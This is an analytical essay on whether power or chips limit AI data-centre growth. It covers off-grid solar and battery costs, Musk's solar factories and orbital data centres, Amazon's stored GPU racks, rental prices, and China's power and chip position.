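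At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk used larger numbers for China, saying it could make 1,500 GW of panels a year and was installing over 1,000 GW. The first number is about right, according to pv magazine USA. The second is more than three times too high. China reported installing a record 315.07 GW in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Elon Musk Says SpaceX, Tesla Eye 100 GW/Year US Solar Manufacturing*, and pv magazine USA expected a policy change to cut installations to less than 250 GW in 2026.

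Musk divided his 1,000 GW by four or five to get about 250 GW of steady power, half of average American consumption. Dividing the official figure the same way gives 63 to 79 GW. That is still more power than all the AI chips shipped worldwide in 2026 need, so his broader point about China still holds.

Batteries are a tighter constraint. The United States is expected to add 20 GW of them in a year. If each can run for four hours, they would hold 80 GWh, about a fifth of the 374 GWh the data centres would need. The data centres would add more than a third to 2024 world demand for lithium-ion batteries, which the IEA put at about 1,000 GWh, most of it for electric cars.

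Some buyers already reserve batteries long before they need them. In October 2026 the Taiwanese company Apollo Power ordered 260 Tesla Megapacks, roughly 1 GWh, for delivery from the end of 2027, according to Teslarati's *Tesla begins groundworks on $10B 'Project Crystal Sun' in Texas* (2026). Only about 33 were for customers who had signed contracts. Apollo's chairman said large batteries were in short supply worldwide, though he also had to justify buying so many without customer contracts for most of them.

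### Tariffs, land and permits

Musk said on Cheeky Pint that powering xAI's Colossus with solar would be much easier without tariffs. He put Chinese solar cells at $0.25–0.30 per watt and American tariffs at "several hundred percent".

A tariff of 300% would raise the price to $1.00–1.20 per watt. But S&P Global expects an entire solar farm in Texas to cost $1.12 per watt in 2028, including the land works, frames, wiring and labour. American developers evidently expect to pay far less than Musk's rate, probably because tariffs vary by country and company, and some panels are made in America.

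Even a 300% tariff on panels would not make a solar-powered data centre unaffordable. It would add $3–4 billion to the cost of the 4.3 GW of panels needed for each gigawatt of load, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre. But it would make solar much less attractive relative to a gas plant, which may cost less than the tariff alone.

Land is cheap, but a solar site needs a lot of it. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) assumes 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, so 104 GW would cover about 680 square miles, a small area relative to the United States. Musk told the Davos audience that a square of solar panels 100 miles on each side could power the whole country. He had the right scale, though at 4.17 acres per megawatt and a capacity factor of 25%, the panels would need about 13,000 square miles rather than 10,000.

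Solar power can require a lot of land at an individual site. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500 MW data centre with solar farms covering 19.7 square miles, not much less than Manhattan. It would need about 5 million panels, which at 600 W each add up to 3 GW, or six times the load rather than four. Gas generators for the same site would fit on 0.04 square miles.

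Suitable land exists in the American Southwest. A study by Kyle Baranko of Paces, a company that finds sites for energy projects, and colleagues at Scale Microgrids and Stripe found room there for 1,200 GW of data centres on parcels near gas pipelines, and 95% of the parcels were privately owned, according to pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024). Building on private land avoids the federal approvals needed in much of Nevada.

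Landowners still have to agree to sell, and neighbours can object. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported that developers planned 59 data centres with their own power supplies, totalling about 90 GW, but that local opposition and doubts about reliability were getting in the way. Most of those plans rely on gas. A solar site produces less pollution and noise but takes up hundreds of times more land.

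### The worst week of the year

Two places can get the same amount of sun in a year but need very different power systems. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California, both with about 5 kWh of sunlight per square metre per day. Solar power with batteries cost $0.21 per kWh in Colorado and $0.61 in California. Because the batteries have to last through the longest stretch of weak sunlight, the cost depended far more on the worst five days than on the yearly average.

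Their model covers the continental United States. For each location, they calculated the hourly load of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, including cooling, and simulated the sunlight, panels and batteries hour by hour. They then used a computer search to find the cheapest system that could carry the full load in at least 99% of hours in a typical year. Simulating real weather from 2010 to 2023 instead raised the estimated cost by about 4.5%, because a typical year leaves out some of the worst cloudy spells.

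The last few percent of reliability are expensive because they require extra panels and batteries. Going from 90% to 99% saves computing worth about $0.20 per kWh, which more than covers the added cost in most climates. Going from 99% to 99.9% saves only a tenth as much, and Newkirk and colleagues found no location where it was worth the money.

They also found that solar sites could save an average of 18% by using direct current (DC) throughout. Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, but the grid uses alternating current (AC), so a conventional site converts the power back and forth. Some of the safety equipment for a large DC site isn't yet on the market, so the first such sites may not save that much.

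Most developers would add some gas generators instead of building enough panels and batteries to get through the worst week. Baranko and colleagues modelled thousands of combinations of panels, batteries and gas generators and summarised the results in North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. The next table shows their results alongside those of two other studies. The studies use different prices and reliability standards, so comparisons within a study are more useful than comparisons between studies.

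| Study | Power supply | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Baranko and colleagues | Gas only | Starting point |
| | 44% solar, the rest gas | Nearly the same |
| | 90% solar, the rest gas | $23 more |
| S&P Global, West Texas | Gas only | $61 |
| | Solar and batteries | $130 |
| Newkirk and colleagues, West Texas | Solar and batteries, DC | $270 |
| | Solar and batteries, AC | $330 |

Solar can supply the first 44% of a site's electricity at almost no extra cost, because panels save fuel whenever the sun shines and the site can use most of their power straight away. A higher share requires batteries for the night. Supplying the last 10% from solar would require batteries that sit full for most of the year, so gas is cheaper for that part.

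S&P Global's solar system costs about half as much as the ones in Newkirk's study, largely because it is less reliable. S&P Global sized the batteries for a day of low average sun, and warned that they would not fully power the site through several cloudy days or when snow covers the panels. It assumed that all the solar power passes through the batteries, which overstates the losses because much of the power could go directly to the chips.

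For a 1 GW site, the $23 premium comes to about $200 million a year, or 2% of what the computing rents for. Scale Microgrids, which co-wrote the study, builds such systems and so had an interest in the result. But S&P Global, which has no such interest, also suggests that a mix of gas and solar may be the best balance.

The shortage of generators still limits sites that combine solar panels and batteries with gas. When the batteries run down in a cloudy week, gas has to supply nearly all the power, so a site that gets 90% of its energy from the sun may need almost as many generators as one that runs on gas alone. They can be cheap, inefficient models, because they supply only a tenth of the site's energy and so burn little fuel. A developer who wants to avoid generators has to build enough panels and batteries for the worst week, or pause some of the chips when power runs short.

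Hydrogen might eventually fill the gap. A site could make it from surplus solar power in summer, store it underground and turn it back into electricity in winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen*, one of the few studies of this idea, estimates that adding hydrogen would save a 1 GW site $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone. That is about $126 per MWh, almost as much as the total cost per MWh of S&P Global's solar system, so the batteries-only system in the comparison must be very expensive. The hydrogen system would need a salt cavern near the data centre.

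### How much is an early start worth?

Solar power with batteries is rarely the cheapest option, but Newkirk and colleagues argue that it is often the best one because it is quick to build. They assume a solar site takes 24 months, a gas plant about four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years. Baranko and colleagues think a well-planned solar site could take 12 to 18 months.

To put a price on the delay, Newkirk and colleagues multiply the hours that chips spend waiting by $2.40, the rent for an H100. For 100,000 GPUs this comes to about $175 million a month. They add it to the cost of the electricity and compare the totals:

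| Assumption about gas | Solar cheapest | Gas cheapest | Grid cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant takes four years | 85% of locations | Almost none | 15% |
| Gas plant takes three years | 56% | 35% | 9% |

The first two rows show how much the result depends on how soon gas power is available. A three-year wait is realistic for large turbines, but the study leaves out piston engines, and xAI installed its first rented turbines at Southaven in less than 20 weeks. Where a developer can get generators and permits that quickly, solar loses its main advantage, which is speed.

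The value of $2.40 an hour is also debatable. It is the right figure for a company that has already bought its chips and can't run them. A company that buys its chips later loses the rent but avoids the cost of owning them, which Patel estimates at about $1.40 an hour, so its loss is closer to $1.00. Newkirk and colleagues calculated the value at which solar and the grid are equally good choices in each place, and the median was $1.61. At $1.00, the grid would be the better choice in more than half of the country, and solar would be better mainly in the sunniest parts.

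Computing would still be profitable on expensive solar power. At $0.27 per kWh, the full cost of an H100 would rise from $1.40 to about $1.78 an hour, well below its rental price.

Few companies have tried to power data centres this way. In August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data centre running on the mix of 90% solar and 10% gas, and he suggested starting with 1 MW and working up to 100 MW. His own company works on software for such sites. At about the same time, the AI cloud company Crusoe was testing a small off-grid solar system with the battery recycler Redwood Materials, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*.

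Reinhardt also proposed practising with cryptocurrency miners, which can stop at any moment without losing much work. *Off-grid and on-site* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that FFD Power, a battery company, is building a system like this for a mining company in the Nevada desert.

### Musk's panel factories

Musk's answer to the tariffs is to make panels in the United States. He said in Davos that SpaceX and Tesla were separately working towards 100 GW a year of American solar manufacturing, and that it would take about three years. pv magazine USA couldn't tell whether he meant 100 GW each or together. Two weeks later, on Cheeky Pint, he said both companies had "a mandate to get to 100 gigawatts a year", which sounds more like 100 GW each. He wanted them to handle every step from raw materials to finished cell.

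At a capacity factor of 25%, a factory making 100 GW of panels a year would support 25 GW of new load each year. Two such factories would support 50 GW, more than twice the 21 GW of data centres that SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add in 2026.

Very little of this capacity exists yet. Tesla has made its own rooftop panels in Buffalo, New York, since late 2025, in a plant with a reported capacity of 300 MW a year, or 0.3% of 100 GW.

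The first big factory is Project Crystal Sun, near Houston. Tesla told the state of Texas that it planned to build the factory by 2028 and have it running by 2029 (Cirrone 2026, *Tesla files plans for proposed $10.1B Texas solar manufacturing plant*). About $8.6 billion of the budget is for equipment and $1.5 billion for real estate (Asianet Newsable, *Tesla Kicks Off Work On Project Crystal Sun*). The factory will make silicon ingots, wafers, cells and panels. Local officials approved tax breaks in September and October, and by 9 November 2026 crews were levelling the ground.

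Teslarati doesn't give the factory's capacity in gigawatts, but its other figures suggest that production will start slowly. Commercial production begins in the first quarter of 2029, just after Musk's three years end. Tesla expects about 1,900 permanent workers in the first year and 9,712 by 2033. If output grows in proportion to the workforce, the factory will make about a fifth as much in 2029 as in 2033.

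SpaceX has started by buying equipment. 郑 (2026) reported in *马斯克光伏布局加速* that the German company Singulus announced a contract on 10 November to supply SpaceX with a production line for heterojunction cells, an efficient type of solar cell that combines two forms of silicon. The line is due in the first half of 2027, and Singulus plans to deliver more afterwards. SpaceX wants cells for use both on satellites and on the ground.

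### The case for orbit

Musk thinks that land and permits will limit solar power on Earth, and that AI companies should put their data centres in space. In the right orbit, a satellite is almost always in sunlight, so it doesn't need to store power for the night, and there are no clouds or air to dim the sunlight.

Musk says a panel produces about five times as much in orbit as on the ground, which is easy to check. A panel that averages 25% of its capacity on the ground gains a factor of four from constant sunlight. Musk puts the loss in the atmosphere at about 30%, and avoiding it adds another factor of 1.4:

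4 × 1.4 = 5.6

Google says a solar panel in space can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth, which fits a less sunny place where panels average about 18% of their rated output. Panels for space can also be lighter, because they don't need thick glass or heavy frames to survive wind and hail.

On Cheeky Pint, Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months (by February 2029), and perhaps within 30 (by August 2028). He also predicted that in five years SpaceX would be launching at least a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing a year, more than the total on Earth.

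Musk's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that even free electricity would save only 10–15% of a data centre's cost, while a satellite has costs that a building doesn't. Musk replied that the problem was the availability of power, not its price. His argument is much weaker if companies can get enough power on the ground by paying more for it.

### Ten thousand launches

Musk expects a satellite to provide 100 kW of computing for every tonne it weighs, including panels and radiators. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, would carry about 100 tonnes per flight in this calculation:

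100 GW ÷ 100 kW per tonne = 1 million tonnes

1 million tonnes ÷ 100 tonnes = 10,000 flights

Ten thousand flights a year is more than one an hour. Musk thinks 20 or 30 rockets would be enough if each could fly again after about 30 hours. Thirty rockets would make 8,760 flights a year at that pace, so SpaceX would need about 34, plus spares. Musk said the company was preparing for 10,000 launches a year, and possibly 20,000 or 30,000.

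At 100 kW per tonne, each kilowatt needs 10 kg in orbit. Google estimates that computing in space could become practical around 2035 if launch prices fall to roughly $200 per kilogram, from $1,500–2,900 now, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. The cost of launching a gigawatt is then:

| Launch price per kilogram | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| $1,500–2,900 | $15–29 billion |
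| $200 | $2 billion |

A gas plant on the ground costs $1.5–3.5 billion per gigawatt, about as much as launching a gigawatt of satellites would cost at $200 per kilogram. At today's prices, the launch would add 30–58% to the cost of a $50 billion data centre. SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, for less than it charges customers, but satellites that produced only 50 kW per tonne would need twice as many flights.

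Each tonne put into orbit also takes 10 to 30 tonnes of rocket fuel, Aaron Boley, an astronomer at the University of British Columbia, said in KALW's *Google’s Project Suncatcher aims to put data centers in space* (2026). At that rate, launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would take 10 to 30 million tonnes of fuel. Boley warns that much of the exhaust could end up in the upper atmosphere.

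### Heat, repairs and lasers

A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it away. An ideal surface at 60°C radiates about 700 W per square metre. A flat radiator emitting from both sides would need roughly 0.7 square kilometres for each gigawatt, and somewhat more to make up for heat from the sun and the Earth. The solar panels would cover several times that area, so cooling is possible in principle, but it is much less certain that the radiators can be light enough for 100 kW per tonne.

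Radiation can flip bits in a chip's memory. Google used a particle accelerator to expose its chips to as much radiation as they would get in five years in orbit. Restarting the chips usually cleared the errors, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*.

Permanent failures are harder to deal with, because no technician can replace a broken part in orbit. Musk proposes running chips on the ground first, since most faulty ones fail early, and he says the rest are quite reliable. This delays the chips' start of work, as do building them into a satellite, testing the satellite and waiting for a launch. At Patel's rental prices, each month of delay costs about $1 billion per gigawatt, and the delay offsets some of the time saved by not waiting for a power plant.

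Large training jobs also need very fast connections between chips, and cables can't link separate satellites. Google's design would use lasers to connect 81 satellites flying within a kilometre of each other. Google plans to test laser links between two satellites in 2027.

Answering users' requests is easier to split among satellites, and Musk expects these requests to make up most of the work. A 4-tonne satellite generating 100 kW per tonne would have 400 kW, enough to power almost three of Nvidia's GB300 racks, so it could run many models on its own.

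### What is in orbit now

The tests so far are tiny. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched one Nvidia H100 and trained a small AI model on it. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a satellite the size of a refrigerator with four of its TPUs and about 1 kW of solar panels. The satellite will run experiments for a year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*.

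Google's chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they must shut down to cool, so the satellite doesn't yet provide the constant computing that is the main reason for going to space. Google describes the project as research and built this satellite to find out what fails. The Indian company TakeMe2Space, which also wants to build data centres in orbit, sent hardware up on the same rocket.

SpaceX has far larger plans. It has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered AI satellites. In summer 2026 it joined Nvidia to develop a proposed fleet of that size, called Starmind AI1. If each satellite weighed 4 tonnes, the fleet would provide 400 GW and take 40,000 Starship flights. In September the Center for Space Environmentalism urged the FCC not to treat "4-tonne orbital data centers" like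 ordinary communications satellites.

SpaceX would earn money from launching data centres into space, and according to Scripps News the idea helped sell its shares when it went public in 2026. Google, which would pay for its launches, expects them to become cheap enough around 2035. Jeff Bezos, whose company Blue Origin also builds rockets, expects gigawatt-scale data centres in space in ten years or more.

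Moving to orbit would not increase chip production. Patel thinks the world's EUV machines could support roughly 200 GW in 2030 if they made only AI chips. Musk predicts a few hundred gigawatts a year for 2031, which would exceed that. He accepts that chips would be the limit once SpaceX had solved the power problem, and he worries most about memory.

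## Which runs out first, chips or power?

In January 2026, Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that electrical power was the limiting factor for AI. Fortune reported him as saying that very soon, perhaps before the end of the year, "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on". He made an exception for China, where electricity supply was growing fast. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that the company's biggest problem was finding power and finishing buildings near it quickly enough, according to TRT World. Without them, he said, it might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

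Dylan Patel thinks chips are the harder limit. In March 2026 he argued that companies would find enough power, at a price, because the supply chains for power equipment are much simpler than those for chips. The same month, Chiam and colleagues, who work at his firm SemiAnalysis, reported that they had asked every specialist AI cloud company they knew for a small group of GPUs to rent, but other customers had already taken them all.

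Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the answer. Musk's companies plan to make solar panels and launch data centres into space. Microsoft had an interest in denying that it was buying too much computing. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of chip and data centre supply to the companies and investors involved.

### Amazon's stored racks

The best evidence for Musk's view comes from Amazon. On 20 October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails from August showing that its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks that month and another $3 billion every month for the foreseeable future. Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but not enough electricity to run them, so finished racks went into warehouses, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). At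 least one team had no clear plan for getting the incoming racks into data centres. Amazon denied that it lacked an overall plan and told Business Insider that keeping finished hardware close to the sites that will use it was good practice.

The sums in the emails are deliveries that Amazon expected. Public information doesn't show how many racks it actually stored or for how long, as Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* points out, so the sums can only be used to estimate an upper limit. If a rack costs about $4 million, $5 billion buys 1,250 racks, which need about 270 MW at the 215 kW per rack worked out earlier. Another $3 billion a month from September to December brings the total to $17 billion, or 4,250 racks and 0.9 GW. Even if Amazon had switched on none of them by the end of the year, they would be only 2–4% of the 25 to 40 GW of AI chips probably installed or shipped worldwide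 in 2026.

Some of these racks might have waited anyway, in someone else's warehouse. AWS used to take ownership of a rack only after the manufacturer had finished it and sent it to the data centre. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, AWS takes ownership sooner, even if the site isn't ready. This moves the waiting racks onto Amazon's books, and the emails don't show how much of the stock is new.

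Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July that even $220 billion of capital spending would not give the company enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that the shortage could continue into 2027. Its sites lack tradespeople as well as electricity. According to Infobae, an AWS infrastructure manager told staff that plumbers and electricians were so scarce in West Texas that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers, who would stay for two or three years.

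### A third of the power is missing

Morgan Stanley estimated in September 2026 that US data centre developers would be 32 GW short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need. The estimate already allowed for on-site generation and fuel cells, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. The bank's analysts wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", as quoted in The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. They expected the gap to reach 68 GW by 2029.

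The two figures for the gap also give the total:

power needed, 2026–2028 = 32 GW ÷ 0.34 = 94 GW

power available = 94 − 32 = 62 GW

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 21 GW of data centres in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If additions grow at a steady rate between those dates, they will total 93 GW in the first three years (21, 30 and 42 GW). Morgan Stanley's estimate of what developers will need is almost exactly the same, though the match could be partly luck because the two firms may not measure power at the same point. The firms seem to largely agree on how much computing companies want to install, but disagree about whether the last third of it will have electricity.

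Morgan Stanley's estimate has been unstable. In November 2025 the bank put the possible gap in 2028 at 13 to 44 GW, according to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. The bank also earns fees from investors who trade on its research and from companies that borrow to build data centres, though warning of shortages doesn't obviously help it earn fees from those companies.

Morgan Stanley's 32 GW gap is the difference between the power available and the power that its forecast of chip sales would require. Most of those chips haven't been made yet, so the gap would not leave 32 GW of chips in warehouses. Buyers can postpone their orders if they see that a site will be late, and the bank warned that some might postpone or cancel. It still saw no threat to Nvidia's or Broadcom's sales forecasts for 2027, because both companies have good information about where their chips will go. It thought makers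 of memory and optical parts were at greater risk.

Companies can also send chips to other countries. Morgan Stanley cut its forecast of the American share of the world's computing from 60% to 55%, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. The bank already assumes that 14 GW of demand from the big American cloud companies will move to Asia by 2030. It doubts that other countries could take the remaining 32 GW, since Europe is also short of power and building in the Middle East is politically risky.

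### What Nvidia says and what it pays for

Nvidia's latest financial results list shortages of land, power, buildings or capital as possible limits on future sales, according to *AI芯片越造越多*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn about a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording isn't a forecast, and Nvidia's spending is better evidence.

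Nvidia has started to help finance data centre sites. In August 2026 it guaranteed part of the financing for 4.25 GW of data centres in Ohio, which SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing for OpenAI. The guarantees could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion if OpenAI failed to pay its rent, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Each guarantee takes effect only when a building is finished and ready to use, so Nvidia doesn't bear the risk that the power arrives late. It expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Nvidia was also negotiating to buy about 20% of Lancium, a Texas developer, for $2 billion, partly to secure several gigawatts of future power connections for its customers, according to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*.

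Nvidia's commitments to suppliers of parts for its chips rose from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, and multi-year memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Nvidia would be unlikely to sign these contracts if it expected its chips to sit unused, though it could be wrong about demand. Its commitments show that it is worried about both memory and power.

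### How many sites are late?

Sightline Climate, a market research firm, estimated that 30–50% of the data centre capacity due in the United States in 2026 would open late or never. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims) reports that the firm counted at least 16 GW due that year but only about 5 GW under construction. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In February, Sightline knew of only nine outright cancellations.

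In SemiAnalysis's reply, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argued that forecasts like this take press releases at face value. SemiAnalysis's satellite data showed two cloud companies alone building more than 5 GW. Many of the supposedly late projects had no permits, customers or equipment orders, so they were never likely to open in 2026. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the site.

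Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe delays at serious projects. The developer of Nebius's New Jersey data centre promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029 because the campus depends on a gas pipeline that regulators haven't approved. The Week's *Data centers* reports that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice to protect itself legally if events beyond its control delay or end the project.

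SemiAnalysis cites as evidence how little its own forecast has changed. Over six months, its figure for the data centres that the largest cloud companies are building for themselves by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1%. But a stable forecast can still be wrong, and SynMax, a rival that sells satellite data, disagrees using the same kind of evidence. *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers*, from SynMax, puts American additions in 2026 at 14 to 16 GW. SynMax found that about 2 GW of the 21 GW were on sites where nobody had yet cleared the land. Several more gigawatts would have to be built faster than is typical.

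The difference between the two is 5 to 7 GW, or three to four months of building at SemiAnalysis's pace. A Financial Times analysis of SynMax's data also suggested that 40% of the sites due in 2026 were likely to be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies involved denied it. SynMax says most projects run on schedule once construction begins, and the long delays come earlier. Morgan Stanley's newer figures also point to delays more than cancellations. In November it estimated that about 5 GW of American capacity could open in 2029, a year later than planned, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

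### Why old chips cost more to rent

If companies had far more chips than they could use, old chips should be cheap to rent. The H100's rental price did fall, from over $8 an hour during the first rush to about $2, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. But in 2026, when the chip was two generations old, the price rose from just under $2 in January to almost $3 in August, according to data from the firm Silicon Data in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*.

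Estimates of the H100's hourly rent vary. In mid-October an index of transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). It is clearer that rents have risen. Data from the venture capital firm a16z show increases since January of 35% for the H100, 160% for its successor the H200 and 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. a16z invests in AI companies, but several price trackers also show that rents rose.

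In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had also reserved all the computing capacity due to come online until August or September. In October, Patel told Kantrowitz in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?* that demand was still outpacing supply.

This is strong evidence against a general surplus of computing, but much weaker evidence that chips are the scarce part. The price of renting a GPU also covers the building, cooling and electricity, so it rises if any of them is in short supply. A power shortage would raise the rent of chips already plugged in, even while new chips went unused.

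What owners do with their old chips is more informative, because newer chips earn more from the same electricity. The table shows each chip's rent divided by the power a site needs to run it at full load, calculated using Epoch AI's rule of 2.5 times rated power. The Blackwell prices are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | Rent per hour | Site power | Rent per kWh |
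|---|---|---|---|
| H100, mid-October | $2.74 | 1.75 kW | $1.57 |
| B200, 28 November | $9.52 | 3.0 kW | $3.17 |
| B300, 28 November | $10.85 | 3.5 kW | $3.10 |

A kilowatt seems to earn about twice as much running Blackwells as running H100s, though the comparison is rough because these prices come from different indices. An owner with Blackwells in storage and no spare power would gain by removing H100s to free power for them. Ian Nieboer, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, makes a similar argument in On Energy's *The Goal*. If power were the main limit, he wrote in September, owners would retire old GPUs sooner or rent them for less. Instead, they were renewing contracts above the original price. A power shortage should also leave GPUs sitting unused in warehouses, he wrote, and he hadn't seen any. Business Insider's report on Amazon came out the next month.

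Replacing old chips isn't always practical. The old hall may not be able to cool the new racks, and an owner can't remove chips that a customer is still renting. But BloombergNEF has suggested it as a way to add computing before new sites open, according to Wallstreetcn. If many owners began replacing old chips, that would be good evidence that power had become scarcer than chips.

### Idle chips in the middle of a shortage

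Amazon can have racks in a warehouse while its customers can't get enough computing, because at any time some chips have been sold but not yet switched on. Nvidia's data centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about $36 billion a month. The table shows that monthly rate multiplied by the average wait, and the same calculation for all AI chips at 30 GW a year, which is within the range estimated for 2026.

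| Average wait | Nvidia hardware waiting | All AI chips waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $36 billion | 2.5 GW |
| 2 months | $72 billion | 5 GW |
| 3 months | $108 billion | 7.5 GW |
| 6 months | $215 billion | 15 GW |

At this rate of sales, it is therefore normal for billions of dollars of hardware to sit idle. If the wait stays at three months, every chip still gets used, but three months late. A lasting surplus develops only if chips keep arriving faster than sites open, so that the wait keeps getting longer. Buyers would then have good reason to stop ordering.

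Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI boom, estimated in September that $200–300 billion of chips across the industry were in storage or without power. This looks too high, because at Nvidia's current rate of sales it would mean that chips wait roughly six to eight months on average. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers put its new Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time they took with the previous generation. Nvidia has an incentive to publicise its best cases, and smaller companies may be much slower. Patel has seen some cloud companies take six months to get GPUs running. Wallstreetcn puts the assets that AI companies own but don't yet use at nearly $350 billion, but this probably includes unfinished buildings.

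Companies accept the wait because they may not get the chips later. Amazon competes with other cloud companies for Nvidia's racks, and turning down a delivery could mean a later place in the queue. Leaving chips in storage has also cost less in 2026 than it normally would, because rents have risen. A B200 that spent the year in a warehouse earned nothing in that time, but could then be rented out for about twice the January price.

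Zitron argues from the same facts that Nvidia makes its customers take more racks than they need by threatening their future supply, according to TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason*. He has no direct evidence of such pressure. But buyers tend to over-order during shortages, and their extra orders could hide a fall in real demand for some time.

Four measures would help to settle the dispute:

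| Measure | If power is scarcer | If chips are scarcer | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in storage | Grow faster than deliveries | Stay at a few weeks' deliveries | Some at Amazon, no figure for the industry |
| Time from delivery to switch-on | Lengthens | Stays short | About a month for Rubin at the largest clouds, down from two |
| Rental prices | High | High | Rising for old and new chips |
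| Cancelled or postponed chip orders | Increase | Stay rare | Nvidia's data centre sales up 110% in a year |

Rental prices can show whether computing is scarce, but finding out why requires the other measures. The most useful would be the total number of chips in storage, which no company publishes. On the available evidence, chips were probably still the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in late 2026, although power and buildings had become the tighter limit at some American sites. Musk's prediction came true for part of Amazon's fleet but not worldwide. Chips may not stay the tighter limit for long, since Morgan Stanley's forecast covers the period up to 2028 and TrendForce also expects late grid connections to matter much more from that year. But Patel expects a shortage of EUV machines at about the same time.

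### China has the power but not the chips

China installed 315 GW of solar panels in 2025, while Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, sold about 800,000 chips. One year's panels could in principle run more than 50 times as many chips as Huawei sold, though factories, homes and cars use most of China's new electricity. China's lead over the United States in solar power should last. Counting both working and planned projects, China has 1,118 GW of solar farms and the United States has 238 GW, according to Global Energy Monitor figures that Fortune cites.

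China's difficulty is making the chips. ASML sells no EUV machines there, and all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre production uses ASML's older machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Patel expects China to build its own DUV machines by 2030, possibly 100 a year, though he says that number is a wild guess. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to go from a working EUV machine to mass production.

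Memory is a separate obstacle, because the United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Huawei has made up for some of its disadvantage by packaging two processors as one chip. Patel points out that TSMC's customers can do the same with better processors.

Plentiful power helps China use less efficient chips. If a chip needed three times as much electricity as an H100 for the same work, the electricity for one H100's worth of computing would cost 30 cents an hour instead of 10 at the American price of 5.6 cents per kWh implied by Patel's figures. At half that price it would cost 15 cents. Both amounts are small compared with a rent of two or three dollars an hour, so the availability of power matters more than its price. A site with a fixed 100 MW connection could do only a third as much work with these chips. A Chinese developer would be more likely to get the extra 200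 MW needed to make up the difference, which an American developer might wait years for.

But extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that one seller in China was asking 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026. That is about $61,000 per GPU, assuming eight GPUs per server and 7 yuan to the dollar. Patel's $1.40 an hour adds up to about the same amount over five years, but it also covers the building and electricity. SMM, which sells market data, warns against relying on a single quote, though it also reports rising prices for most of the Nvidia chips it follows.

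Even in China, data centers don't always get power in time. SMM describes racks going from 7–10 kW to 20 kW with liquid cooling, while grid connections take as long to build as before. Those racks need far less power than a GB300 rack, which needs 135 kW.

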